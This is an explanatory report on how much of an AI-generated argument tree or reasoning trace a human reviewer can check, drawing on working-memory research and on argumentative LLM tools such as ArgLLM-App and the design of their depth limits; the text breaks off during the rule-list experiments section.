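# How much of an AI-generated argument people can check

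## What reviewers are asked to check and what limits them

AI systems that answer questions can also give reasons for their answers. Some present the reasons as a branching diagram of claims, objections and evidence. Others write a long series of steps that ends in the answer. The text a language model writes before its answer is called its reasoning trace. In either case, a human reviewer can inspect the reasons before deciding whether to accept the answer. This matters most when the reviewer has no independent way to tell whether the answer is right. But the reasons only help a reviewer who can follow them, and people can hold and compare only a few pieces of information at once, a limit psychologists have been measuring since the 1950s.

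### A small example

Suppose a household asks an AI system whether to replace its gas boiler with a heat pump this year. The system answers yes and gives one reason for the answer and one against, with a further reason for and against each of those:

- Replace the boiler this year.
  - For: the heating bill will fall.
    - For: the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity.
    - Against: a unit of electricity costs four times as much as a unit of gas.
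  - Against: the household will not earn back the cost of installation.
    - For: it plans to sell the house in five years.
    - Against: a public grant covers most of the installation.

This is an argument tree, with a conclusion at the root, reasons for and against it on the next level, and reasons for and against each of those below. Its depth is the number of levels below the root, here two. Its breadth is the number of supporters each argument above the bottom row has, which is also the number of attackers, here one. A step is one inference that a reviewer can judge, from stated reasons to the claim they support. For example, inferring something about the heating bill from the pump's efficiency and the price of electricity is one step.

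The reviewer has two jobs. The first is to check whether each statement is true. For example, the reviewer can look at an energy tariff to see whether electricity costs four times as much as gas. The second is to check each link, which means deciding whether a fact, if true, counts for or against the claim above it, and how heavily. Looking up single facts can't settle that. If the old boiler turns nine-tenths of its gas into heat, a unit of its heat costs about 1.1 times the price of a unit of gas, while a unit of heat from the pump costs about 1.3 times that price. The bill goes up, so the main reason for the answer fails even though the statement in its favour is true. If electricity cost only three times as much as gas, the pump's heat would be slightly cheaper than the boiler's, and the objection about price would be true but too weak to matter.

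Every argument except the root has one link to the argument above it, so the seven statements in the example come with six links. Larger trees grow quickly. If each argument has k children (twice the breadth, since supporters and attackers both count) and the tree has depth d, the number of arguments is

1 + k + k² + ... + k^d.

With two children per argument, a tree has 7 arguments at depth 2, 15 at depth 3 and 31 at depth 4. With eight children, it has 73 at depth 2 and 585 at depth 3. ArgLLM-App, a tool that shows people such trees, stops at two levels. A chain, in which each claim has a single reason below it, grows far more slowly and has 201 statements at depth 200. But reasoning traces are seldom simple chains, because later steps tend to reuse results from much earlier ones.

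### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store in which people keep information while they use it. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), a review of experiments on memory and judgement, gives the most famous estimate of its size, seven items. In one of those experiments, people listened to lists at one item per second and could repeat back about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable English words. A word picked from a thousand carries far more information than a binary digit, so if memory had a fixed capacity for information, people should have managed only two or three words. Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of chunks, which are units that a person holds in working memory as single items. He suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was a coincidence.

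How much goes into a chunk depends on what the person knows. Miller describes a demonstration by Sidney Smith, who found that 20 people had spans of nine binary digits and seven octal digits (0 to 7). Smith then taught them to rename groups of binary digits, for example calling 101 "5". After five or ten minutes of study they could all repeat longer binary strings, but not as long as their octal spans predicted. Miller thought they fell short because they lost part of the next group while translating the last one. Smith practised until the translation was nearly automatic, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits. A heating engineer has had that kind of practice with pump efficiencies and fuel prices, and may take in the first branch of the example as a single familiar pattern, while the householder has to remember each piece separately.

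Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that seven is too high. Across many kinds of experiment, Cowan put the limit at three to five chunks on average, with individuals ranging from two to six. People appear to remember more when they can rehearse or group items. Someone might mutter five items under their breath, keep another three in attention, and seem to have a span of eight. Similarly, the letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four to remember. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that blocked such help, for example by making participants repeat an irrelevant word throughout.

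The figure of four does not transfer directly to someone reading an argument tree, because Cowan excluded two kinds of task that resemble the reviewer's. The first is tasks in which the material stays in view, since people can then empty their memory and refill it, as a reviewer can with the tree on a screen. The second is tasks in which people must store items and work on them at the same time, as a reviewer also must. The work uses some of their memory capacity, and some of these tasks are difficult with only three items. Researchers also disagree about what the limit consists of. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two camps, one that believes in a fixed number of slots and another that believes in a shared resource which people can spread over any number of items, with less precision for each. On both views, accuracy falls as reviewers hold more verdicts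 in memory.

A closer analogue to checking an argument is program tracing, which means working out by hand what a computer program will print. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, ran four experiments on it, each with 15 online participants who knew basic Python and were told not to take notes. The first tested only memory. Participants saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then had to supply the value for each name. They got 6.5 right on average when the names were letters and 7.2 when they were nouns. Both averages are nearer to Miller's number than to Cowan's, probably because participants could rehearse the pairs. Scores also varied widely between people, and a third of them averaged nine or better.

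In the second experiment, participants worked through an 11-line program one line at a time, calculating each new value from earlier ones they could no longer see. The average run ended at line 7.9, which the researchers convert into a working capacity of 5.9 variables. That is lower than in the first experiment, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the 101 errors, 53 matched the result of using one variable's value in place of another's. These swaps tended to come later than arithmetic errors (a median of line 7 versus line 3.5), when there were more values to mix up. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found the same pattern with lists of words: as the lists grew, people mostly confused the right word with another word from the list and very rarely with one from outside it. A reviewer can presumably make the same kind of mistake, remembering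 that one of the objections failed but not which one. Someone who swaps two verdicts still has a verdict for every objection, and so may see no reason to recheck them.

The third experiment used arithmetic trees of seven nodes, as many as there are arguments in the heat-pump example. This time participants could view the whole program, but the screen blurred every line except the one under the cursor, to record where they looked. In 55% of trials, participants went to the final result first and then looked up what it depended on. In the rest, they began with the first line and worked towards the result. Those who started from the result returned to each line 1.37 more times on average. They returned most to the lines that combine other lines, as you would expect if they kept losing their place. An argument tree has its conclusion at the top, so most reviewers will start from the conclusion,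 which is the more demanding order.

These results call for caution because participants chose their own order, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and those who went back to a line may still have answered correctly. In the fourth experiment, where participants could open only one part of the program at a time and could not see how the parts fitted together, they went back about equally often in both orders. Crichton and colleagues suggest that people working upwards had lost the layout that guided them before.

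### Reasons that a reviewer must weigh together

Memory span counts separate items, but judging a step often requires seeing how several items bear on one another. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the number of interacting variables a person must represent at once, at the hardest point of the task. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money the diner has, there are two variables, the choice and the money. If the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, there are three. Hunger adds a fourth if it makes the diner spend freely, but only when the diner is not really poor.

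On this measure, a long task can be easy and a short one hard. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them needs much thought. Halford and colleagues give an example of a short, hard task, a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" The answer is Wednesday. Everyone knows the days of the week, but the parts of the sentence mean little until the solver relates them to each other.

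*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues, 2005) later tested the limit directly. Participants looked at bar graphs of fictitious data on everyday topics and completed sentences describing them. All 30 had experience of reading such data. A graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is an interaction of two variables, and each further variable changes the pattern formed by the ones before it. The researchers kept the amount of material as equal as they could, for example by comparing two separate three-way interactions with a single four-way one. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five, participants did no better than chance.

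Participants' confidence fell as well. After the harder problems, they made remarks such as "I just lost track", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release on the study. People who know they are lost can at least stop. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned of a worse failure, in which an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task, leave some factors out, and make the wrong decision. A householder could do this with the heat pump by noting that it is three times as efficient but ignoring the price of electricity.

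The two lines of research may describe a single limitation. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that memory and reasoning have related limits, one on the number of items a person keeps active and one on the number of relationships between them. Some evidence from outside the laboratory appears in *Oersted Lecture 2013* (Redish, 2013), which cites a chemistry exam that 22,000 sixteen-year-olds took in Scotland. The questions differed in how many pieces of information they supplied, how many more the pupil had to recall and how many processing steps they needed. Success dropped sharply once the total reached six. That total combines things that Halford would count separately, and longer questions may have been harder for other reasons, so the exam is better evidence that a limit exists than for any particular number.

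Halford and colleagues describe two ways people can get around the limit. One is to divide the task into parts and deal with them in turn. The other is to collapse several variables into one chunk, which makes some of the relations between them inaccessible. A reviewer who has concluded that "the bill will rise" can easily keep that in mind, but the conclusion no longer includes the price at which it would change. If a later branch of the tree mentions a cheaper night tariff, the reviewer has to go back to the variables behind the conclusion.

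### Two kinds of load

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. Part of it comes from the problem and part from its presentation. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, call these parts intrinsic and extraneous load, and trace both to the number of elements that a person must process together. Learning the chemical symbols takes a lot of work, but the load at any moment is low, because a person can learn the symbol for sodium without knowing the one for chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 takes less work but puts a higher load on a beginner, because the three lines of working contain 15 symbols that make sense only in relation to each other. An expert retrieves the whole procedure from long-term memory as a single element.

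When applied to argument trees, the theory distinguishes the number of arguments from the number of items a reader must relate in a single step. Checking a tree of 73 independent facts is tedious, but a reviewer can take them one by one, whereas a tree of seven arguments can contain a step that relates too many items for a reader to handle at once. Difficulty also depends on how hard each item is to establish, which *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), a benchmark for language models, calls operand complexity. Comparing two legal precedents involves the same number of items as comparing two prices, but it is harder because each precedent takes more work to understand.

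The designer of an explanation can reduce extraneous load without changing the reasoning, for instance by placing the pump's efficiency beside the price of electricity instead of on another screen. Intrinsic load is harder to reduce because, according to Chen and colleagues, it changes only if the material changes or the reader learns more. Changing the material may mean removing reasons. The designer hopes this will improve legibility, which is how easily and correctly a person can follow and check the explanation, but it reduces completeness, which is how much of the reasoning that supports an answer the explanation contains. Progressive disclosure is meant to preserve both by showing a summary first and further detail only on request, though some readers will never open the detail.

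### A model of the verdicts a reviewer must carry

Simple arithmetic can relate these limits to the shape of an argument tree. The calculation models an idealised reviewer and does not measure real ones. This reviewer takes no notes, finishes one branch before starting the next, and judges each argument only after reaching a verdict on all of its children.

In the heat-pump tree, the reviewer starts on the left branch, reaches verdicts on the pump's efficiency and then the price of electricity, and combines them into a verdict on the heating bill. Keeping that verdict in mind, the reviewer moves to the other branch and reaches verdicts on the planned sale of the house and then the grant. The reviewer now has three verdicts in mind. Combining the last two into a verdict on the installation cost leaves two, which the reviewer uses to decide the answer.

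The reviewer holds the most verdicts at once just after judging the last argument on the bottom row. At that point they hold verdicts on k − 1 finished siblings at each of the d levels, plus the verdict on the argument just judged, for a maximum of d(k − 1) + 1.

| Children per argument (k) | Depth (d) | Arguments to read | Links to judge | Verdicts held at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
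| 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 31 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 21 | 20 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 73 | 72 | 15 |
| 8 | 3 | 585 | 584 | 22 |

In this model, breadth adds more to the reviewer's memory load than depth. Adding two levels to the smallest tree adds two verdicts to remember, while going from two children to eight at depth 2 adds twelve. The resulting total of fifteen exceeds every estimate of working memory in the literature above, while the smallest tree's total of three is within nearly all of them. The figures in between don't establish a threshold, because a verdict may take up more or less than one chunk and the reviewer must also remember the current argument.

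Real reviewers might sensibly keep a running impression, such as "mostly in favour so far", instead of eight separate verdicts. With one impression per level plus the current verdict, the peak number of items to remember falls to d + 1, or three for the tree with 73 arguments. This has the drawback that Halford and colleagues attribute to chunking. The impression does not record which objection mattered most, so the reviewer cannot easily revise it when a later argument undermines that objection.

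Pen and paper are the better remedy. Chen and colleagues mention writing elements down as a way to relieve working memory, and a reviewer who marks each argument as sound or unsound doesn't have to remember the verdicts. The reviewer still has to read the arguments and weigh the verdicts. At ten seconds per argument, an optimistic pace for anything that needs checking, reading 73 arguments takes about 12 minutes and reading 585 takes more than an hour and a half. Eight written verdicts under one claim are easy to weigh if each counts on its own, but if the force of one depends on several others, the reviewer faces the same kind of problem as in Halford's bar graphs.

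### Measuring whether the checking worked

Suppose reviewers see 100 AI answers, of which 40 are wrong, and must accept or reject each one. The detection rate is the share of the 40 wrong answers they reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of the 60 right answers they reject. Over-trust means accepting a wrong answer, so a detection rate of 70% here is also an over-trust rate of 30%.

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Psychologists often combine the two in an index called d′ (d-prime), which converts each rate to a score on the normal curve and subtracts the false alarm score from the detection score. A reviewer with 80% detection and 20% false alarms scores 1.68, and one with 50% detection and 5% false alarms scores 1.64. The two are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but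 the second is more reluctant to reject. The index depends on assumptions about how people make such judgements, so it is safer to report both rates as well.

Error localisation is a stricter test because the reviewer must name the step that is wrong. A householder who rejects the heat pump out of a general distrust of AI may be right about the answer without having found an error. Guessing is also less likely to succeed. A coin toss gets accept-or-reject right half the time, but a single fault in the example could be in any of seven statements or six links, so a blind guess has a 1 in 13 chance of finding it.

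The remaining measures are time and effort. Time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a reviewer who returns to a claim several times may be checking it carefully or may have forgotten it. For effort, Halford and colleagues list physical signs of arousal, brain imaging, self-reports, and the decline in performance on a second task done at the same time. Self-reports are the cheapest of these.

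However, reported effort is not a substitute for measuring accuracy. In Halford's experiment with the bar graphs, people felt less sure as they did worse, but they had the whole problem in front of them and could not avoid it. If someone deletes the line about the price of electricity from the heat-pump argument, a reviewer will probably read it faster and rate it as easier to follow, but it will be harder to see that the bill is going to rise.

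## ArgLLM-App: a tool that stops its argument trees at two levels

ArgLLM-App is a web application that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and shows its reasons as an argument tree. Users can read the arguments on each side and change any that look wrong, and the program then recalculates its answer. Dejl, Gorur and Toni explain in *ArgLLM-App* (2026) that it builds trees of at most two levels because deeper ones might overload users. Whether that limit is sensible depends partly on how much readers can take in and partly on what the lower levels contribute to the answer.

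### How the program reaches an answer

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, which they call an argumentative LLM, or ArgLLM, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. An ordinary language model can write out its reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. In an ArgLLM, the language model only writes and scores the arguments, and a fixed formula calculates the answer. Anyone who has the tree and the scores can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

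The program prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument. To add a second level, the program repeats both prompts for each of these arguments. The model then gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength before replies are considered. The claim at the root gets either a neutral 0.5 or a score of its own. The formula combines the scores from the bottom of the tree upwards, and the program labels the claim true if the root's final score is above 0.5. Freedman and colleagues chose that threshold because it suited the task, and did not tune it. Researchers call this kind of scored tree a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF ("bipolar" because it contains both support and attack).

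A base score combines the two things a reviewer has to check into one number. The prompt instructs the model to consider both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the statement above it. An argument that is true but barely relevant can get the same 0.4 as one that is highly relevant but doubtful, and a reviewer who sees the 0.4 can't tell which is the case. The model gives no reasons for its scores, although the tree fully explains how they lead to the answer.

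The usual formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It starts by combining the strengths of an argument's supporters, s₁ to sₘ, into a single number:

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)...(1 − sₘ)

Each supporter closes part of the gap to 1 that the others leave. Supporters of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, combine to 0.8. The attackers combine in the same way into a number a, and an argument with no supporters or no attackers has a zero in that place. If the argument's base score is b, its final strength is

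b + (1 − b)(s − a), if s is at least as large as a;

b − b(a − s), if a is larger.

An argument's strength rises from b towards 1 when support outweighs attack, and falls from b towards 0 when attack outweighs support. The difference between s and a determines what fraction of that distance it moves. Arguments on the bottom row have no replies, so they keep their base scores.

The heat-pump example has seven arguments, which is also what ArgLLM-App produces at depth 2 and breadth 1. Here it is with invented scores:

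| Argument | Base score | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the boiler this year | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| For: the heating bill will fall | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| For the bill falling: three units of heat per unit of electricity | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Against the bill falling: electricity costs four times as much as gas | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Against: the household will not earn back the cost | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| For not earning it back: a sale in five years | 0.3 | 0.3 |
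| Against not earning it back: a public grant | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The argument about the heating bill has more support than attack, so it rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.84. The objection about cost has more attack than support, so it falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. The root then becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.36) = 0.74, and the program recommends the heat pump.

### What a correction can change

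Suppose the reviewer reads the terms of the grant, finds that it covers much less than the program assumed, and lowers its score from 0.7 to 0.3. Support for the objection now equals the attack on it, so the objection returns to its base score of 0.6. The root becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.6) = 0.62, so the answer is still yes, but by a smaller margin.

The reviewer could not have reversed the answer by correcting any single score on the bottom row. Moving any one of those four scores as far as possible against the heat pump lowers the root only to 0.56. Below the root, only the heating-bill argument's score can reverse the answer by itself, and the reviewer would have to cut it from 0.8 to 0.2 or less.

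The reviewer has grounds to reject that argument because, at these prices, the bill will go up. The natural way to enter this objection is to raise the score of the argument about the electricity price from 0.4 to 1. But the heating-bill argument then falls only to 0.48, since the pump's efficiency still counts in its favour at 0.6, and the program still recommends the heat pump. The formula treats efficiency and price as separate contributions, one for and one against, but the effect on the bill depends on the ratio between them. A reviewer who has worked this out can lower the heating-bill score directly, but the tree then won't record the reason.

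Corrections also affect the root less the deeper they are in the tree. Suppose each argument has one supporter and one attacker, and every argument above the corrected one has a base score of 0.5. Both versions of the formula then reduce to 0.5 + 0.5 × (s − a), so a change in an argument's score moves its parent's score by half as much, and the effect on the root halves with each further level. A reviewer working down the tree also has twice as many arguments to check at each level.

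Breadth weakens corrections far more. When each argument has four supporters and four attackers, all scored at 0.5, the supporters have a combined score of 0.94. Lowering one supporter's score by 0.4 reduces the combined score by only 0.05 and the parent's score by 0.025.

| Level of the corrected argument | Arguments on that level, breadth 1 | Change in the root, breadth 1 | Arguments on that level, breadth 4 | Change in the root, breadth 4 |
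|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 64 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.05 | 512 | 0.0001 |

The figures are for a correction of 0.4 and would change somewhat with other base scores. In the heat-pump tree, the correction to the grant moved the root by 0.12 instead of 0.1 because the objection above it started at 0.6. But a reviewer who finds a real mistake among the 64 arguments at the bottom of a broad tree should expect almost no change in the answer. The root will move noticeably only if many of the scores are wrong in the same direction.

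### What contestability guarantees

Freedman and colleagues call the ability to correct the tree contestability, and present it as one of the method's main attractions. To define it, they call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the root contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The grant is pro, for example, because it attacks an objection to the heat pump. They prove that with DF-QuAD, in trees of any depth and breadth, raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the root's score, and raising the base score of a con argument never raises it. The same holds for adding a new argument of either kind.

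Changing a score therefore never moves the claim's strength in the wrong direction. A user who objects to one of an ordinary chatbot's reasons has no such assurance about how the objection will affect the answer. However, the properties still allow corrections that have no effect. If one supporter of a claim has a strength of 1, the combined support is 1 whatever the other supporters' scores are, so a reviewer who changes those scores won't change the result.

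According to Freedman and colleagues, a different formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies stricter versions of both properties. Under it, a correction always moves the root in the right direction unless the root is already at 1. ArgLLM-App users can select this formula in the settings. In the heat-pump tree, it gives the root a strength of 0.54 instead of 0.74, and the correction to the grant then lowers that only to 0.52. The choice of formula therefore affects the root more than the correction does here, and the text of the arguments would not help a reviewer choose between formulas.

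Neither property depends on whether the reviewer is right. In one published example, a program using the Mixtral model wrongly rejected a claim because an argument against it had a score of 0.9. A user noticed a fallacy in that argument and lowered its score to 0.5, and the program then accepted the claim. Someone who mistook a sound argument for a fallacy could make a correct answer wrong in the same way. How often people do each has to be measured, and in 2024 Freedman and colleagues were still planning to evaluate the method with people.

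Giving each link its own weight can fix some of the trouble with merged scores. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights in trees and other networks, keeping them separate from the arguments' base scores. The householder could then leave the pump's efficiency as a true statement, set the weight of its link to the heating bill to 0, and raise the argument about the electricity price to 1. The heating-bill argument would fall to 0 and the root to 0.32, so the answer would be no. The householder still has to understand the problem first, but the tree can record the conclusion.

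Yin and colleagues also designed an algorithm that starts from the strength a user wants and finds link weights that produce it. They tested it on synthetic networks, without human participants. The algorithm uses a measure of how sensitive the root is to each link. That measure could help a reviewer find where a mistake would matter most, but using the algorithm to reach a preferred answer doesn't involve any checking.

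Another open question is how much small differences in the scores matter. It is hard to justify giving an argument 0.7 rather than 0.65, so an answer that depends on that difference deserves little trust. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose using the same formulas to rank several options, such as treatments for a patient. They want the ranking to stay stable when scores change slightly, but say it is unclear whether the existing formulas ensure this.

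In ArgLLM-App, a correction affects only the question at hand. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a related system, ArgEval, in which corrections last. ArgEval uses clinical guidelines to build one general argument tree for each treatment of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For each patient, it then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet. Doctors can correct the general trees, so their corrections also apply to later patients. In a case study, corrections prompted by a single case substantially improved the system's recommendations overall. A mistaken correction would also affect later patients, so the reviewer's accuracy matters more than it does in ArgLLM-App.

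### Where the limit falls

Users of ArgLLM-App choose an argument tree's depth (1 or 2) and breadth (up to 4) before asking a question. Dejl and colleagues say they stop at two levels "to avoid overloading the users" and leave deeper trees that avoid this problem to future work.

The depth limit restricts the size of the tree only loosely. At depth 2, a tree has 7 arguments with a breadth of 1, 21 with a breadth of 2, 43 with a breadth of 3 and 73 with a breadth of 4. The app won't generate a tree with three levels and a breadth of 1, which has only 15 arguments. The idealised reviewer in the previous section, who takes no notes, has to remember up to 15 verdicts at once for the tree of 73 arguments but only 4 for the tree of 15. If overload is the concern, a limit on the total number of arguments would address it better, perhaps combined with a lower limit on breadth.

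There is still reason to be wary of depth in particular, because a reader has to work out whether an argument on the third level helps or hurts the claim at the top, and each attack along the way reverses the answer. For example, an attack on an attack on a supporter helps the top claim. The formula for memory load leaves out this work, which may well be what makes deep trees confusing. The app colours supports green and attacks red, but this shows only how an argument relates to its parent, so the reader still has to work out how it affects the top claim.

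Users can get around the limit by hand. Every argument has buttons for adding a supporter or an attacker, and the example on Ukraine shows a user about to add a supporter to an argument on the bottom row, which would start a third level. Users can also type information into the chat, and the program can turn it into new arguments and attach them where they seem relevant. A third level built this way is probably much easier to cope with than one the program generates everywhere, because users add to it only where they have something to say, and whoever wrote an argument already knows what it means. A colleague who opens the tree later would still have to work out what the added arguments mean.

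### What a second level does for accuracy

Four groups have compared one-level trees with two-level trees, and their results suggest that ArgLLM-App's answers would not be much better if it allowed deeper trees. The averages below are unweighted means of the published figures.

| Method and task | Comparisons | Correct with one level | Correct with two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM on true-or-false claims, root fixed at 0.5 (2024) | 22 | 61.0% | 62.2% |
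| ArgLLM on the same claims, root scored by the model (2024) | 22 | 66.7% | 66.0% |
| ArgEval on brain tumour treatments (2026) | 8 | 73.3% | 72.9% |
| ArgLLM on the outcomes of debates (2026) | 1 | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg on the outcomes of debates (2026) | 1 | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| ArgLLM on true-or-false claims, larger model as judge (2026) | 15 | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Adaptive Reasoning Trees on the same claims (2026) | 15 | 69.0% | 56.3% |

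The first two rows are dated, since they come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, covering common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exams. They also tested GPT-4o on the medical claims. With the root's score fixed at 0.5, adding a second level improved accuracy in 15 of the 22 comparisons and reduced it in 5. When the model scored the root itself, a second level improved accuracy in 4 and reduced it in 12. Most of the differences are only a few points, and with 500 claims per set, any one of them could be due to chance.

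The method of scoring the root claim affected accuracy much more than the tree's depth did. In one-level trees, letting the model score the claim directly improved accuracy in 21 of the 22 comparisons, by 5.7 points on average. This is a problem for anyone checking the answer, because the root's initial score is the one number in the tree with no arguments behind it. In one published example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain ends up at 0.75, with a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking argument scored 0.70. If the root had started with a neutral score, the formula would have given 0.575. The model must have initially scored the claim at about 0.7, so the arguments account for only a small part of the result.

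ArgEval's averages were nearly identical with one level and two, but the effect of the second level varied widely between setups. Dejl, Williams and Toni tested it on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, and measured how often its scores matched labels based on rules that an oncologist had reviewed. They tried two models, each with and without a scored root and with and without a template for medical arguments. A second level improved the match in four of the eight setups and worsened it in the other four, with changes ranging from a gain of 16 points to a loss of 11. One badly built tree can cause a change that large because the system reuses each general tree for every patient. The second level improved the ranking of treatments in six of the eight setups, but it also required the models to write 1.7 to 3.4 times as much text. Dejl and colleagues also stopped ArgEval at two levels,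 expecting that more would bring diminishing returns, higher costs and more cognitive load. They measured the costs at one and two levels, but assumed the effect on users.

The most recent comparison, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026), uses a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It covers 2,186 yes-or-no questions about how debates ended, such as which side won over more of the audience or whether the US Supreme Court ruled for the petitioner. Asked directly, the model got 74.4% right. ArgLLM did worse, and adding a second level made it slightly worse again. The loss was largest on Oxford-style debates, where accuracy fell from 53.3% to 48.6%, though accuracy rose a little on two of the other five sets.

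The Qnt-Arg method generates one first-level argument for each speaker in the debate. At the second level, each speaker contributes two more, so a debate with eight speakers goes from 9 arguments to 25, including the root. Adding the second level produced two more correct answers out of 2,186. Two other choices made a bigger difference. Accuracy was 3.7 points higher when a separate model scored the root than when the root started at 0.5, and 1.7 points higher when arguments had separate scores for validity and for their relation to the parent. Separate scores should also help reviewers, because a base score combines both judgments in one number.

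The second level sometimes mattered. In a debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, Qnt-Arg had to predict whether the side in favour had gained more support. Two second-level arguments questioned whether the opponents' emotional anecdotes would win over undecided voters. They raised the root's score from 0.492, which would have given the wrong answer, to 0.526. A reviewer who saw only the first level would have missed both arguments.

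Adaptive Reasoning Trees are the one clear case in which depth hurt accuracy. In *ART*, by Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), a judge model compares every supporter of a claim with every attacker, and their scores are adjusted according to which won. With one supporter and one attacker per argument, adding a second level lowered accuracy by between 5 and 21 points in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. ArgLLM gained about a point on average from a second level with the same models, claims and judge, so the extra level alone can't explain the drop. The comparisons are probably the cause. When an argument has only two replies, a single verdict decides between them, and a wrong verdict low in the tree distorts everything above it. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that errors can spread through the tree on complex claims.

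Their figures show little benefit from either breadth or depth, though they conclude that breadth helps more. With a single level, going from one supporter and one attacker to two of each raised average accuracy by 0.1 points for their own method and by 1.0 for ArgLLM. ArgLLM-App lets users increase breadth to four, which gives them considerably more to read.

None of these comparisons goes beyond two levels, so a third might still help. They also don't measure how much a second level helps a reviewer. For example, a heat-pump tree with a single level would leave out the price of electricity, which the householder needs to see that the bill will rise. A second level might therefore make the reader's judgment more accurate even if it doesn't make the program more accurate.

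### What is known about readers

Testing that would mean giving people trees of different depths, some with wrong answers, and recording which answers they accept. Dejl and colleagues report no such test of ArgLLM-App, so for now the two-level limit is based on the designers' judgement. No study since 2025 appears to have varied the depth of argument trees in this way.

The nearest evidence comes from *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compared argument maps with ordinary text in an experiment with 204 people but did not vary depth separately. Before the experiment, the researchers asked ten daily users of language models how such maps should look. One suggested three to four layers of three to five boxes each. ArgLLM-App's two levels and the root make three layers, so its depth fits that suggestion, but its breadth may not. The suggestion allows at most 20 boxes in total,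 while the app's largest tree has 64 in the bottom row alone.

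## Rule-list experiments: which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Besides capping depth, a designer could keep an explanation manageable by capping the number of statements, their length, or the number of intermediate claims between the evidence and the conclusion. Two studies from Harvard University and Google Brain compared changes like these one at a time, using lists of rules instead of argument trees. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues asked people to check recommendations against the rules that supposedly produced them. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues repeated the work with a wider range of tasks. In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules themselves to imitate the output of a machine-learning system.

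### What the participants did

The rules were about aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Some participants checked meals and others checked medicines. In one item from the 2018 study, it is the weekend, the alien is coughing, and the system recommends some ingredients. Under the first rule, an alien that is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy". The last rule gives the alien's tastes on a windy weekend, and fruit with grains satisfies it. A glossary lists the foods in each category, with bagels, rice and pasta under grains. To reach the correct answer, that the recommendation fits, the reader has to work out that the coughing alien is windy, apply the last rule, and check the ingredients against the glossary.

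Participants took the rules as given and judged only whether the recommendation followed. The task therefore involves checking links but not facts, and every link has a definite right answer.

Each study had six experiments, three on meals and three on medicines. One pair varied the length of the list, from two to ten rules, and of each rule's conclusion, from two to five terms. Another pair varied the number of intermediate concepts, like "windy", from one to five. Half of these lists gave each concept a name, and the other half spelled it out ("coughing or checking the news") wherever it applied. The last pair varied how many times the same condition appeared.

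The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. There was no time limit. They dropped everyone who failed the practice questions and a few who spent very long on a single item, which left 452 of 600 recruits in 2018 and 367 of 900 in 2019. The 2019 participants also had to predict what the system would recommend, and to say whether changing one observation about the alien would change a recommendation's suitability.

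### More time, but few extra errors

The table gives the extra seconds that each change added to correct answers. The ranges cover meals and medicines.

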